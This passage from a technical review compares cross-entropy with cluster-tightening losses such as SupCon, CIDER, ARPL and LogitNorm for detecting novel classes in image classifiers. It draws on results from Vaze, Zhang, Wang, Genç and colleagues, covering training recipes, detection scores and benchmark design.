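Vaze and colleagues also retrained ARPL+CS and OSRCI with longer schedules and better augmentation. The table shows AUROC before and after retraining, with averages recalculated over all six standard benchmarks.

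| Method | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, old baseline | 67.7 | 57.7 | 79.0 |
| Cross-entropy, retrained, MSP | 90.1 | 82.7 | 92.8 |
| Cross-entropy, retrained, MLS | 93.6 | 83.0 | 94.6 |
| ARPL+CS, published | 91.0 | 78.2 | 93.0 |
| ARPL+CS, retrained | 93.9 | 82.5 | 94.5 |
| OSRCI, published | 69.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| OSRCI, retrained | 87.2 | 62.6 | 86.6 |

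After retraining, cross-entropy with MLS and ARPL+CS differed by 0.03 points on average. The comparison was fair to ARPL+CS, because Vaze and colleagues retuned its augmentation and label smoothing and, on TinyImageNet, used a smaller batch size and learning rate that suited it better. ARPL+CS took three times as long as cross-entropy to train on that dataset.

The tie depends on which score is used. With MSP, cross-entropy would still trail by 1.7 points. But MLS is closer to ARPL's own score, which is also a raw output, the largest distance between an image's features and any reciprocal point.

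With the new recipe, OSRCI gained 17 points on CIFAR-10 but was still 20 points behind cross-entropy on TinyImageNet. Vaze and colleagues retrained only its final classifier, so better artificial images might have improved it further.

OpenHybrid, which models how common each kind of feature vector is, shows the limits of training every method with the same recipe. Its published AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 95.0%, higher than the retrained cross-entropy result, but Vaze and colleagues fell well short of its published results when they trained it themselves. The published version used 10,000 epochs and batches of 1,024 images, while theirs used 600 epochs and batches of 128. OpenHybrid may need that much training, and the comparison doesn't show how well cross-entropy would do with the same budget.

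In a separate test on CIFAR-100, Vaze and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 200 epochs with each loss. Cross-entropy with MLS beat ARPL+CS by 4.7 points of AUROC when the novel images came from CIFAR-10 and by 5.4 points when they were house numbers. ARPL had much lower accuracy than cross-entropy in the CIFAR-100 results discussed earlier, so a weaker classifier may explain part of this gap too.

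Better training has not been shown to close the far-OOD gap that CIDER's inventors reported. Vaze and colleagues took well-trained WideResNet-40 networks from another group and tested them with MLS on six novel sets, almost the same collection used to test CIDER. Average AUROC was 95.1% for CIFAR-10 and 80.8% for CIFAR-100, below CIDER's published 97.26% and 87.67%. But the architectures differ, and Vaze and colleagues did not test the networks with KNN, so the gap can't be attributed to the loss.

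### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Small benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 leave it unclear what counts as a new class, because a network trained on six very different objects has little basis for deciding which differences matter. Vaze and colleagues therefore built the Semantic Shift Benchmark. Three of its four datasets contain many varieties of one kind of thing:

- CUB has 200 bird species, of which 100 are known.
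- Stanford Cars has 196 car models, of which 98 are known.
- FGVC-Aircraft has 100 aircraft variants, of which 50 are known.

The fourth is ImageNet, with the easy and hard novel classes described earlier. The difficulty of a novel bird species depends on how many visual attributes, such as bill shape and breast colour, it shares with its closest known species. Easy novel aircraft come from manufacturers absent from the training data, while the hardest belong to the same family as a known aircraft. The hardest novel cars differ from a known class only in model year.

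For the three specialized datasets, Vaze and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 pre-trained without labels on photographs of places, because ImageNet pre-training would have exposed the network to some of the "novel" classes. They trained it with each loss for 600 epochs, using plain ARPL because ARPL+CS needed too much memory. The table gives AUROC for easy and then hard novel classes.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy, MLS | ARPL |
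|---|---|---|
| CUB | 88.3 / 79.3 | 83.5 / 75.5 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 90.7 / 82.3 | 87.0 / 77.7 |
| ImageNet | 78.7 / 72.8 | 79.3 / 74.0 |

Cross-entropy led by about four points on birds and aircraft, although Vaze and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable. Accuracy on birds was almost the same for both, at 86.2% and 85.9%, so it doesn't explain the lead there.

ARPL stayed slightly ahead of cross-entropy on Stanford Cars in both AUROC and OSCR, with OSCR scores of 92.8% and 82.3% against 92.2% and 81.1%. It also had a higher AUROC on ImageNet, but there Vaze and colleagues took a finished cross-entropy network and trained it for ten more epochs with ARPL, while the baseline had no extra epochs. A short ARPL stage may therefore help a little, but the result is weaker evidence about ARPL as a replacement for cross-entropy. In later large-scale tests by Wang and colleagues, cross-entropy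 networks outperformed ARPL ones.

Vaze and colleagues' results show how much an undertrained cross-entropy baseline can exaggerate another method's advantage. But the method that well-trained cross-entropy matched, ARPL, has no clustering term, so it is an inference that cross-entropy would also match SupCon or CIDER.

### SupCon with a stronger recipe

According to *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024), Xu, Shen and Zhao were the first to apply SupCon to open-set recognition, in 2023. Their method, ConOSR, adds augmentation and softened labels. Kundu and colleagues tested SupCon and ConOSR using most of Vaze and colleagues' recipe, including the same kind of small network, 600 epochs, RandAugment and MLS. They compared the results with the published cross-entropy figures. In the CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 columns, the network learns four CIFAR-10 classes and must reject 10 or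 50 classes from CIFAR-100.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.6 | 97.9 | 96.5 | 83.0 |
| SupCon | 94.04 | 98.25 | 97.03 | 82.86 |
| ConOSR | 94.55 | 98.22 | 97.04 | 83.40 |

SupCon beats cross-entropy by 0.3 points on average. This may overstate its advantage, because Kundu and colleagues tried several temperatures for SupCon and reported the one with the best open-set AUROC on each benchmark. SupCon was also trained on twice as many image views in the same number of epochs. These results make a large advantage for SupCon on near-OOD images unlikely.

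On the three specialized datasets, Kundu and colleagues found that cross-entropy did better than SupCon overall. With a temperature that varied during training, cross-entropy had AUROCs of 93.33% and 85.45% on easy and hard cars, while SupCon had 92.40% and 81.87%.

That comparison put SupCon at a disadvantage, because memory limits forced Kundu and colleagues to use batches of only 12 images. With 100 equally common bird species, the chance that at least one of the other 11 images shares a given image's class is about 10%. For the other 90% of images, SupCon can only pull together two views of the same photograph, so it can hardly tighten a class.

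*SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used much larger batches, with 128 images on each of four processors. It compared SupCon and ConOSR with SpHOR, a prototype loss that three of the same researchers had developed in *SphOR* (2025). The squared distance between unit vectors z and μ is 2 − 2z·μ. Substituting this into SpHOR's main term gives CIDER's compactness term with smoothed labels, so SpHOR is the loss most similar to CIDER in these experiments.

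The averages below are calculated from their MSP results on birds, cars and aircraft, with equal weight for easy and hard novel classes.

| Loss | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.8 |
| SupCon, no label smoothing | 76.5 |
| SupCon, label smoothing | 78.0 |
| SpHOR without MixUp | 77.4 |
| ConOSR, which uses MixUp | 80.2 |
| SpHOR, which uses MixUp | 81.2 |

SpHOR beat cross-entropy by 4.4 points, but removing MixUp cuts that lead to 0.6 points, which is smaller than the variation between training runs in many of the individual tests. SupCon without smoothing did no better than cross-entropy. The table has no row for cross-entropy with MixUp, so we can't tell whether cross-entropy would have gained as much. In the CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet tests described earlier, MixUp helped cross-entropy only slightly on similar novel classes.

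Label smoothing improved detection even though it weakens the pull that defines these losses. Bahavan and colleagues prove that in SupCon and SpHOR, the labels affect only the attraction between an image and its class, not the force that spreads images apart. With ε = 0.3 and 100 classes, smoothing moves almost 30% of SpHOR's pull from an image's own class to the others. SupCon's average still rose by 1.4 points with smoothing, mostly on the easy novel classes, which suggests that the strongest pull doesn't give the best detection.

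Bahavan and colleagues then varied the smoothing by image. Images the network might confuse with another class got less smoothing, and therefore a stronger pull, while clear examples got more smoothing. Clusters became tighter in 11 of 12 settings and farther apart in all 12. But average AUROC with MSP rose by only 0.6 points for SupCon and 0.4 for SpHOR, so these changes in geometry had little effect on detection.

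Bahavan and colleagues' networks were also much weaker than those of Vaze and colleagues. On birds, SpHOR with MLS had 77.05% accuracy and AUROCs of 82.18% and 70.90% on easy and hard novel species. Vaze and colleagues' well-trained cross-entropy network had 86.2% accuracy and AUROCs of 88.3% and 79.3%. Bahavan and colleagues used smaller images, 200 epochs instead of 600 and different pre-training, any of which could account for the difference. The cross-entropy baseline that SpHOR beat still had considerable room for improvement.

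## Shared benchmarks that rerun the methods

When Zhang and colleagues tested CIDER and cross-entropy on the same images with the same KNN score, CIDER kept an advantage only on far-OOD images, and only for two of four training datasets. On near-OOD images, it tied with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and trailed it by seven AUROC points on CIFAR-100. CIDER may have had too little training in this benchmark, but that would explain some of the results better than others.

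### What OpenOOD v1.5 holds fixed

Zhang and colleagues reviewed the test settings of more than 100 recent papers and found little consistency in the datasets used. Some methods had been trained or tuned on the final test images. OpenOOD v1.5 gives every method the same test images and sets aside separate images for tuning.

| Training data | Network | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Digits, house numbers, textures, scenes |
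| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | Digits, house numbers, textures, scenes |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-200 consists of 200 of ImageNet-1K's classes. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from the hard novel classes of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. NINCO has 5,879 hand-selected images, and OpenImage-O comes from the Open Images collection.

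Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 scenes from Places365 to keep known classes out of the novel sets. They also left out the resized version of LSUN, because its artifacts make detection trivial. The benchmark also omits cropped LSUN, the dataset that contributed most to CIDER's original CIFAR-100 results.

For the first three training datasets, Zhang and colleagues trained the cross-entropy networks for 100 epochs and averaged three runs of each method. For ImageNet-1K, they used one network per method. The cross-entropy network was an existing pretrained ResNet-50. For the other losses, they used networks released by the losses' inventors where possible and otherwise fine-tuned the pretrained ResNet-50 for 30 epochs.

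For tuning on the CIFAR datasets, the benchmark sets aside 1,000 images from known classes and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes that don't appear in the final test. These images were used to choose the settings of the detection scores and the best version of each network from its training run. The benchmark describes no similar search over training settings, which came from each method's inventors where possible. It therefore standardizes the test images but not the tuning of the losses.

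SupCon is not among the roughly 40 methods in the benchmark, so most of its evidence on cluster-tightening losses comes from CIDER.

### CIDER and cross-entropy with the same score

The table shows the AUROCs that Zhang and colleagues report for the two losses, both with KNN. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs.

| Training data | Near, cross-entropy | Near, CIDER | Far, cross-entropy | Far, CIDER |
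|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.64 ± 0.20 | 90.71 ± 0.16 | 92.96 ± 0.14 | 94.71 ± 0.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.18 ± 0.15 | 73.10 ± 0.39 | 82.40 ± 0.17 | 80.49 ± 0.68 |
| ImageNet-200 | 81.57 ± 0.17 | 80.58 ± 1.75 | 93.16 ± 0.22 | 90.66 ± 1.68 |
| ImageNet-1K | 71.10 | 68.97 | 90.18 | 92.18 |

CIDER's far-OOD lead on CIFAR-10 and its near-OOD deficit on CIFAR-100 are both several times larger than the variation between runs. On ImageNet-200, CIDER's results varied about ten times as much as cross-entropy's. The one-point near-OOD gap could easily be chance, and with only three runs, even the 2.5-point far-OOD gap is uncertain. On ImageNet-1K, CIDER scored two points higher than cross-entropy on far-OOD images and two points lower on near-OOD ones, but with only one network per loss, we can't tell how much either difference would vary.

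The choice of score again makes a large difference. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, CIDER leads cross-entropy scored with MSP by 2.7 points on near-OOD images and 4.0 points on far-OOD images. Scoring cross-entropy with KNN instead removes almost all of the near-OOD lead and more than half of the far-OOD lead.

KNN isn't always the best score for cross-entropy, though. On ImageNet-1K, MSP had a near-OOD AUROC of 76.02%, seven points above CIDER's, but its far-OOD AUROC was seven points below. ASH beat CIDER on both, with 78.17% on near-OOD and 95.74% on far-OOD. Picking the best of 20 cross-entropy scores after seeing the test results is somewhat unfair to CIDER. But MSP is the simplest score and needs no tuning, and it still beat CIDER on near-OOD images for every training dataset except CIFAR-10.

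### House numbers and digits

*RankOOD* (2026), a paper on a newer detection method, lists the benchmark's results separately for each novel dataset. The table below gives CIDER's AUROC minus that of cross-entropy with KNN, in points.

| Novel images | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR dataset (near) | −0.26 | −9.47 |
| Tiny ImageNet (near) | +0.38 | −4.69 |
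| Digits (far) | −0.96 | −14.22 |
| House numbers (far) | +5.39 | +13.02 |
| Textures (far) | +0.55 | −1.45 |
| Scenes (far) | +2.00 | −5.00 |

Most of CIDER's far-OOD gain on CIFAR-10, and its only gain on CIFAR-100, comes from images of house numbers. Without them, CIDER's far-OOD average would lead by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and trail by 6.9 points on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-200, CIDER trailed on all five novel datasets, by between one and just over three points.

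CIDER did no better than cross-entropy at telling CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 ones, which is surprising because its inventors found that it separated the two groups by 31 degrees on average, compared with 7 degrees for cross-entropy. The angles were measured on different networks from those in the benchmark, which may explain some of the discrepancy. AUROC also depends on how much the scores of known and novel images overlap, and a wider average gap doesn't reduce the overlap if the scores within each group spread out too.

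The rerun agrees with the original CIDER paper more closely on shared test sets than in the overall averages. Both tested CIFAR-100 networks on house numbers, textures and Places365. On those three sets, CIDER's average lead over cross-entropy with the energy score was 5.8 points in the original paper and 4.6 points in the rerun, which used a smaller network. When cross-entropy uses the KNN score instead, the lead in the rerun falls to 2.2 points.

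CIDER's far-OOD lead on CIFAR-100 became a deficit largely because the rerun changed the detection score and the test images. The original tests included LSUN, where CIDER did very well, while the rerun included handwritten digits, where it did very badly. The near-OOD deficit doesn't contradict the original main results, because those included no near-OOD images.

### ARPL, CSI, NPOS and LogitNorm

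Zhang and colleagues also tested several other losses and training methods. Each cell gives near-OOD AUROC, then far-OOD AUROC.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, MSP | 88.03 / 90.73 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| Cross-entropy, KNN | 90.64 / 92.96 | 80.18 / 82.40 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
| ARPL | 87.44 / 89.31 | 74.94 / 73.69 | 82.02 / 89.23 | 76.30 / 85.50 |
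| CSI | 89.51 / 92.00 | 71.45 / 66.31 | not run | not run |
| NPOS | 89.78 / 94.07 | 78.35 / 82.29 | 79.40 / 94.49 | not run |
| LogitNorm | 92.33 / 96.74 | 78.47 / 81.53 | 82.66 / 93.04 | 74.62 / 91.54 |

ARPL did slightly better than cross-entropy with MSP on ImageNet-1K and worse everywhere else. CSI, which uses contrastive learning without class labels, classified only 61.60% of known CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 77.25% for cross-entropy. This lower accuracy may explain its poor detection on that dataset.

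NPOS creates artificial outliers in feature space and, like CIDER, trains the network without a final classification layer. Its far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-200 was the highest in the main results, at 94.49%, and varied by only 0.07 points between runs. ASH reached 93.90% with an ordinary cross-entropy network, and 95.01% when that network was trained with PixMix augmentation. On near-OOD images, NPOS trailed cross-entropy with KNN on all three datasets. These results don't separate the effect of the artificial outliers from the effect of the rest of NPOS's training.

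LogitNorm is cross-entropy with one extra step. It divides the logits by the length of the logit vector before applying softmax:

L = −log [ exp(l_y / (τ|l|)) / Σ_j exp(l_j / (τ|l|)) ]

Here l is the vector of logits, |l| its length, l_y the logit of the correct class and τ a temperature. Doubling every logit leaves this loss unchanged, so training with LogitNorm can't keep lowering the loss by scaling up the logits of easy images, as it can with cross-entropy. LogitNorm has no term that pulls images of the same class together.

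LogitNorm beat CIDER in seven of the eight comparisons, all except far-OOD images on ImageNet-1K. On CIFAR-10, it led CIDER by 1.6 points on near-OOD images and 2.0 on far-OOD images. LogitNorm's closed-set accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.30%, slightly below cross-entropy's 95.06%, so higher accuracy doesn't explain the gain.

Compared with cross-entropy and MSP, LogitNorm improved far-OOD detection on all four datasets, by about three to six points. Near-OOD detection improved only on CIFAR-10 and fell by 0.7 to 1.8 points on the other three. CIDER's results against MSP follow the same pattern. Since LogitNorm has no clustering term, the trade-off between near- and far-OOD detection may come more from rescaling than from tight clusters.

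Averages over a few far-OOD datasets also hide large differences between the methods. On CIFAR-100, LogitNorm had an AUROC of 90.69% on digits and 72.37% on textures, while CIDER had 68.14% and 82.21%. A different mix of far-OOD images could easily reverse their ranking.

### Small datasets and ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues conclude that special training methods excel on small datasets, while scores applied to ordinary cross-entropy networks lead on ImageNet. On the small datasets, they single out LogitNorm and RotPred, neither of which has a clustering term. RotPred also trains the network to predict how far an image has been rotated. On CIFAR-10, its AUROCs were 92.68% on near-OOD images and 96.62% on far-OOD images, both higher than CIDER's.

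The CIFAR-100 results only partly support their conclusion. RotPred reached 88.40% on far-OOD images, well above the best cross-entropy score of 82.92%. But on near-OOD images, no training method beat cross-entropy with MLS (81.05%) without using extra images as examples of novelty.

On ImageNet-1K, cross-entropy with ASH had the highest AUROC on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. Of the seven special training methods tested there, CIDER had the best far-OOD result and the worst near-OOD result. CIDER's KNN scoring explains much of its weak near-OOD result, since switching from MSP to KNN lowers cross-entropy's AUROC on the same images by almost five points. The remaining two-point gap between the cross-entropy and CIDER networks could come from the loss or from other differences in training.

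### Did the benchmark undertrain CIDER?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the more complicated training methods might need larger models or longer training to do well on ImageNet. This is a reasonable defence of CIDER, which its inventors trained for 500 epochs on the CIFAR datasets. The benchmark's default is 100 epochs, but Zhang and colleagues used each method's official settings "whenever possible". They don't report the number of epochs, batch size or temperature they used for CIDER in their paper.

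Two results support the defence. CIDER's three ImageNet-200 runs varied widely, which could mean that its settings didn't suit that dataset. ARPL's recipe also seems to have been unsuitable for CIFAR-100. Its ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 70.70% in OpenOOD, while Wang and colleagues reached 78.86% with ARPL+CS on the same type of network. The artificial samples in ARPL+CS may explain some of that difference, but it seems too large for them to explain all of it.

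The CIFAR-100 results for CIDER are harder to explain by undertraining. An undertrained network should be worse on most novel images, but CIDER's AUROC on house numbers was 97.17%, higher than the 95.16% the CIDER paper reported with a larger network. Its AUROC on Places365 was also a point higher than the paper's. It was clearly lower only on textures, by eight points.

PALM, the successor to CIDER that uses several prototypes per class, also trailed cross-entropy on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100. Its inventors ran it on this benchmark themselves and had every reason to train it well. Two of CIDER's four authors, Yiyou Sun and Yixuan Li, also co-wrote the OpenOOD v1.5 paper, which makes a careless rerun of CIDER less likely.

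The cross-entropy networks may also have been undertrained, since they were trained for 100 epochs, while Vaze and colleagues trained their strongest baselines for 600. A fair test of the defence would train networks with both losses for longer.

### Cross-tests by Wang, Vaze and Han

Wang and colleagues ran such a test with ARPL+CS, but not with CIDER or SupCon. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a short and a long recipe and used MLS to measure AUROC on six far-OOD datasets.

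| Recipe | Accuracy, cross-entropy | AUROC, cross-entropy | Accuracy, ARPL+CS | AUROC, ARPL+CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 92.27 | 85.10 | 92.99 | 90.18 |
| Long | 95.45 | 94.38 | 91.02 | 95.05 |

The short recipe runs for 100 epochs, with tenfold drops in the learning rate. The main text gives the long recipe as 200 epochs, but the supplement lists the same ARPL+CS results under a 600-epoch recipe. Both losses improved with longer training, and the lead of ARPL+CS shrank from 5.1 points to 0.7. For ARPL+CS, the long recipe also lowered accuracy by two points while raising AUROC by almost five, so choosing between the two networks by accuracy would have meant choosing the worse detector.

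The short recipe resembles the one used to train the cross-entropy baseline in CIDER's original CIFAR-10 tests, so longer training might have improved that baseline too. But that baseline was two points more accurate than Wang and colleagues' short-recipe network, so longer training might have helped it less.

On CIFAR-100, ARPL+CS led cross-entropy by 2.7 points on average, at almost the same accuracy. The entire lead came from two of the six novel sets, iSUN and the resized version of LSUN that OpenOOD excludes. ARPL+CS was about eight points ahead on each. On the other four sets, the two losses' averages were within 0.1 points of each other.

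Wang and colleagues then repeated the comparison on larger images, using a ResNet-50 and the Semantic Shift Benchmark. The table gives AUROC with MLS, first for easy novel classes and then for hard ones.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | ARPL |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.28 / 75.05 | 79.92 / 74.60 |
| Birds | 88.29 / 79.33 | 83.50 / 75.49 |
| Cars | 94.03 / 82.24 | 94.78 / 83.63 |
| Aircraft | 90.65 / 82.55 | 87.04 / 77.71 |
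| Average | 84.05 | 82.08 |

ARPL+CS led by 92.30% to 90.32% on the four small-image open-set tests but trailed by two points on larger images. The large-scale results are close to those Vaze and colleagues reported earlier, but the two papers share two authors and the same benchmark, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

Outlier exposure declined even more on the larger datasets. It was the best method on CIFAR-10, but on the larger datasets it averaged 80.81% with photographs of places as outliers and 71.12% with a broad set of web photographs. Wang and colleagues traced its earlier success to outlier images that happened to resemble the test images. Similarly, in OpenOOD, a CIFAR-100 network trained with outlier exposure had an AUROC of 99.89% on Tiny ImageNet, which resembled its outliers, but only 76.70% on CIFAR-10.

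Wang and colleagues recommend MLS and energy as the most reliable of the scores they tested. But they didn't test KNN, so we can't tell from their advice which score is best for a clustered network.

### New objects or new styles

Wang and colleagues also tested whether detectors flag known classes in an unfamiliar style, such as drawings and sculptures of ImageNet objects. Cross-entropy with MLS separated these images from ordinary photographs with an AUROC of 86.71%, higher than its 80.28% for easy novel classes. ARPL scored 82.77% on the same test. Wang and colleagues count flagging such images as a success because classifiers are less reliable on them, so a warning is useful.

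For someone who wants to find novel classes, flagging an altered image of a known class is a false alarm. Zhang and colleagues count it as one in a "full-spectrum" version of their benchmark, which adds corrupted, redrawn and newly collected images of known classes to the known test set. On ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD AUROC of cross-entropy with MSP fell from 76.02% to 60.79%, and most other methods lost more than ten points.

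These results are a reason to value near-OOD gains more than far-OOD gains, which may come from detecting differences in image style alone. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection of images, so style helps much less in telling them apart, and CIDER showed no advantage on that pair.

### Newer methods on the same benchmark

*RankOOD* compares its method with 35 others under the OpenOOD protocol, and no clustering loss ranks first. The method trains a network to put all the classes in a fixed order for each known class. For an airplane, the order might start with airplane, ship and bird. Novel images are less likely to reproduce the whole order, which helps the detector identify them.

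The table gives average AUROC over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. *RankOOD* labels ImageNet-200 as TinyImageNet, but the baseline numbers are OpenOOD's ImageNet-200 results. CRAFT is an earlier method that also uses class rankings, and GEN is a score computed from the softmax probabilities of an ordinary cross-entropy network. G-ODIN splits the network's confidence computation into two parts.

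| Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| RankOOD | 85.39 | 89.65 |
| CRAFT | 85.22 | 88.95 |
| LogitNorm | 84.49 | 90.44 |
| Cross-entropy, GEN | 84.40 | 87.46 |
| Cross-entropy, KNN | 84.13 | 89.51 |
| CIDER | 81.46 | 88.62 |
| G-ODIN | 81.18 | 91.17 |

RankOOD leads cross-entropy with GEN by only one point on near-OOD images, and the training was again unequal. *RankOOD* trains its own networks for about 300 to 500 epochs, while its cross-entropy results match those of OpenOOD's 100-epoch networks. Among methods that used no outlier images, cross-entropy with GEN still had the highest near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100, at 81.31%.

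This comparison doesn't include PALM, but its developers' own results are the best evidence for clustering on this benchmark. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 and far-OOD images for CIFAR-100, PALM scores higher than any method in the comparison that was trained without outlier images. But on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, it scores more than four points below cross-entropy with GEN.

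## Experiments that change the loss and hold the rest fixed

When researchers match the training, cluster-tightening losses show no consistent advantage over cross-entropy. In the best-controlled of these experiments, cross-entropy detected novel classes best on ImageNet-200, a triplet loss did slightly better on CIFAR-10, and results on CIFAR-100 were mixed. But that experiment changed the detection score as well as the loss, and it left out SupCon and CIDER. Two other studies tested SupCon with more than one score. When the novel classes resembled the training classes, whether SupCon beat cross-entropy could depend on the score.

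### Four losses on one network

Genç and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with cross-entropy, prototype, triplet and average-precision losses, using OpenOOD's datasets and splits. They ran every combination five times, with the same optimizer, batch size and number of epochs for each loss (100 on the CIFAR datasets and 90 on ImageNet-200). They tuned the learning rate separately for each loss, cross-entropy included, using accuracy on held-out images of known classes.

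The average-precision loss is a useful control because it has no clustering term. It ranks the images in a batch by their score for a class, and it falls as images of that class move up the ranking. If the ranking for "airplane" is airplane, ship, airplane, cat, the precision is 1 at the first airplane and 2/3 at the second, because two of the top three images are airplanes. The average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83, so the loss for that class is 1 − 0.83, or 0.17. The full loss is the sum of the losses for all classes.

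The ± figures below are standard deviations over the five runs.

| Training data | Loss | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 94.95 | 88.23 ± 0.42 | 90.98 ± 0.47 |
| | Prototype | 95.06 | 87.87 ± 0.37 | 91.28 ± 0.51 |
| | Triplet | 93.56 | 88.85 ± 0.20 | 92.25 ± 0.58 |
| | Average precision | 94.93 | 88.80 ± 0.19 | 92.34 ± 0.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.10 | 80.94 ± 0.24 | 80.46 ± 0.75 |
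| | Prototype | 78.18 | 79.95 ± 0.33 | 79.85 ± 1.42 |
| | Triplet | 69.00 | 76.95 ± 0.27 | 80.50 ± 1.05 |
| | Average precision | 77.21 | 79.32 ± 0.27 | 77.68 ± 1.15 |
| ImageNet-200 | Cross-entropy | 86.66 | 83.54 ± 0.19 | 91.16 ± 0.25 |
| | Prototype | 86.07 | 80.78 ± 0.17 | 89.73 ± 0.23 |
| | Triplet | 68.12 | 74.44 ± 0.14 | 84.70 ± 0.23 |
| | Average precision | 86.71 | 82.47 ± 0.20 | 90.54 ± 0.28 |

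On CIFAR-10, triplet loss beat cross-entropy by 0.6 points on near-OOD images and 1.3 points on far-OOD images. The average-precision loss beat cross-entropy by nearly the same margins, so a gain of this size doesn't require a loss that pulls classes together. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy led on near-OOD images and tied with triplet loss on far-OOD images. On ImageNet-200, cross-entropy led on both.

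Genç and colleagues checked the differences with Welch's t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the spread of the runs in each group. They tested only neighbours in each ranking, so they did not compare triplet loss directly with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10. For that pair, applying the same test to the published averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.03 for near-OOD images and 0.006 for far-OOD images. The near-OOD result is weak evidence, because one or two of the 27 neighbouring pairs across the nine rankings would pass the 5% threshold by chance even if all four losses were equally good. On ImageNet-200, cross-entropy's leads over the prototype and triplet losses are more than five times the standard deviations. Its far-OOD lead over the average-precision loss is only 0.6 points, a little over twice the standard deviations.

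The triplet networks classified poorly on the two larger datasets, with accuracies 8 and 19 points below cross-entropy's. Genç and colleagues suspect that informative triplets become harder to find as the number of classes grows. The batch sizes are consistent with this, since an image in a random batch has about 13 others of its own class on CIFAR-10 but only about 1.3 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. Better sampling might help triplet loss a great deal, so its ImageNet-200 result is weak evidence against clustering in general.

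The prototype networks did not have this problem. On CIFAR-100 they were a point more accurate than the cross-entropy networks but a point worse at detecting near-OOD images, so the more accurate networks were again the worse detectors.

### Each loss came with its own score

For networks trained with cross-entropy or the average-precision loss, Genç and colleagues scored novelty by the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is high when a network spreads its probability over many classes. For triplet loss, they used the distance to the nearest training image. For the prototype loss, they used separate validation images of known and novel classes to choose the score, picking entropy on CIFAR-10 and maximum softmax probability (MSP) on the other two datasets.

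Triplet loss's gain on CIFAR-10 could therefore come from the score alone. In the earlier OpenOOD results, switching cross-entropy from MSP to KNN raised CIFAR-10 AUROC by 2.6 points on near-OOD images and 2.2 on far-OOD images, more than triplet loss gained here. Cross-entropy with KNN reached 90.64% and 92.96% there, compared with 88.85% and 92.25% for the triplet networks. The two sets of cross-entropy networks seem similar enough to compare, since their CIFAR-10 results with probability-based scores differ by less than 0.3 points.

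Genç and colleagues argue that using the same score for every loss would need extra assumptions, such as a way to turn triplet features into class probabilities. That is true of MSP, but KNN needs only features, which all four losses produce. Scoring all 60 trained networks in the experiment with KNN would have required no further training.

The prototype loss had the opposite problem, because its score ignores most of what tight clusters are supposed to provide. The network computes its class probabilities from squared distances:

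p_c = exp(−τ|f − m_c|²) / Σ_k exp(−τ|f − m_k|²)

Here f is the feature vector, m_c the prototype of class c, and τ sets how sharply probability falls with distance. Expanding the square gives

|f − m_c|² = |f|² − 2f·m_c + |m_c|²

The term |f|² is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. This leaves an ordinary logit, 2τf·m_c − τ|m_c|², with weights 2τm_c and a bias that depends on the prototype's length. Apart from the separate centre term, this prototype loss is cross-entropy with a restricted bias.

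The cancellation also affects detection. With τ = 0.1 and two classes, an image at squared distances 1 and 31 from the prototypes gets probabilities of 95% and 5%. An image at squared distances 101 and 131 gets the same probabilities, though it is ten times farther from its nearest prototype, so MSP and entropy each give the two images the same score. The distance to the nearest prototype would separate them, but Genç and colleagues discuss this score without testing it.

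### How much tightening did the prototype loss do?

Only the centre term explicitly tightens the clusters. It is the squared distance to the prototype, multiplied by a weight λ. The chosen values of λ were small, at 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.001 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200.

The strength of the centre term's pull depends on the size of the distances as well as on its weight, so a small weight can still have an effect. In a ten-class network with τ = 0.1 and equally spaced prototypes, the other prototypes must be at a squared distance of about 68 for an image on its own prototype to get a probability of 99%. An image at a squared distance of 4 from its prototype has a cross-entropy of 0.01 if its probability is also 99%. The centre term adds 0.04 with λ = 0.01 and 0.004 with λ = 0.001. Even these small weights could therefore matter late in training, when cross-entropy has little left to correct,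 but they would hardly matter early on, when cross-entropy for ten classes is around 2.3.

The published formulas sum the cross-entropy over all images but average the centre term. If the code does the same, a batch of 128 images like the one above has a total cross-entropy of 1.28 and a centre term of only 0.04 or 0.004, so the tightening would be very weak throughout. If the formulas just leave out a division by the number of images, the earlier figures apply.

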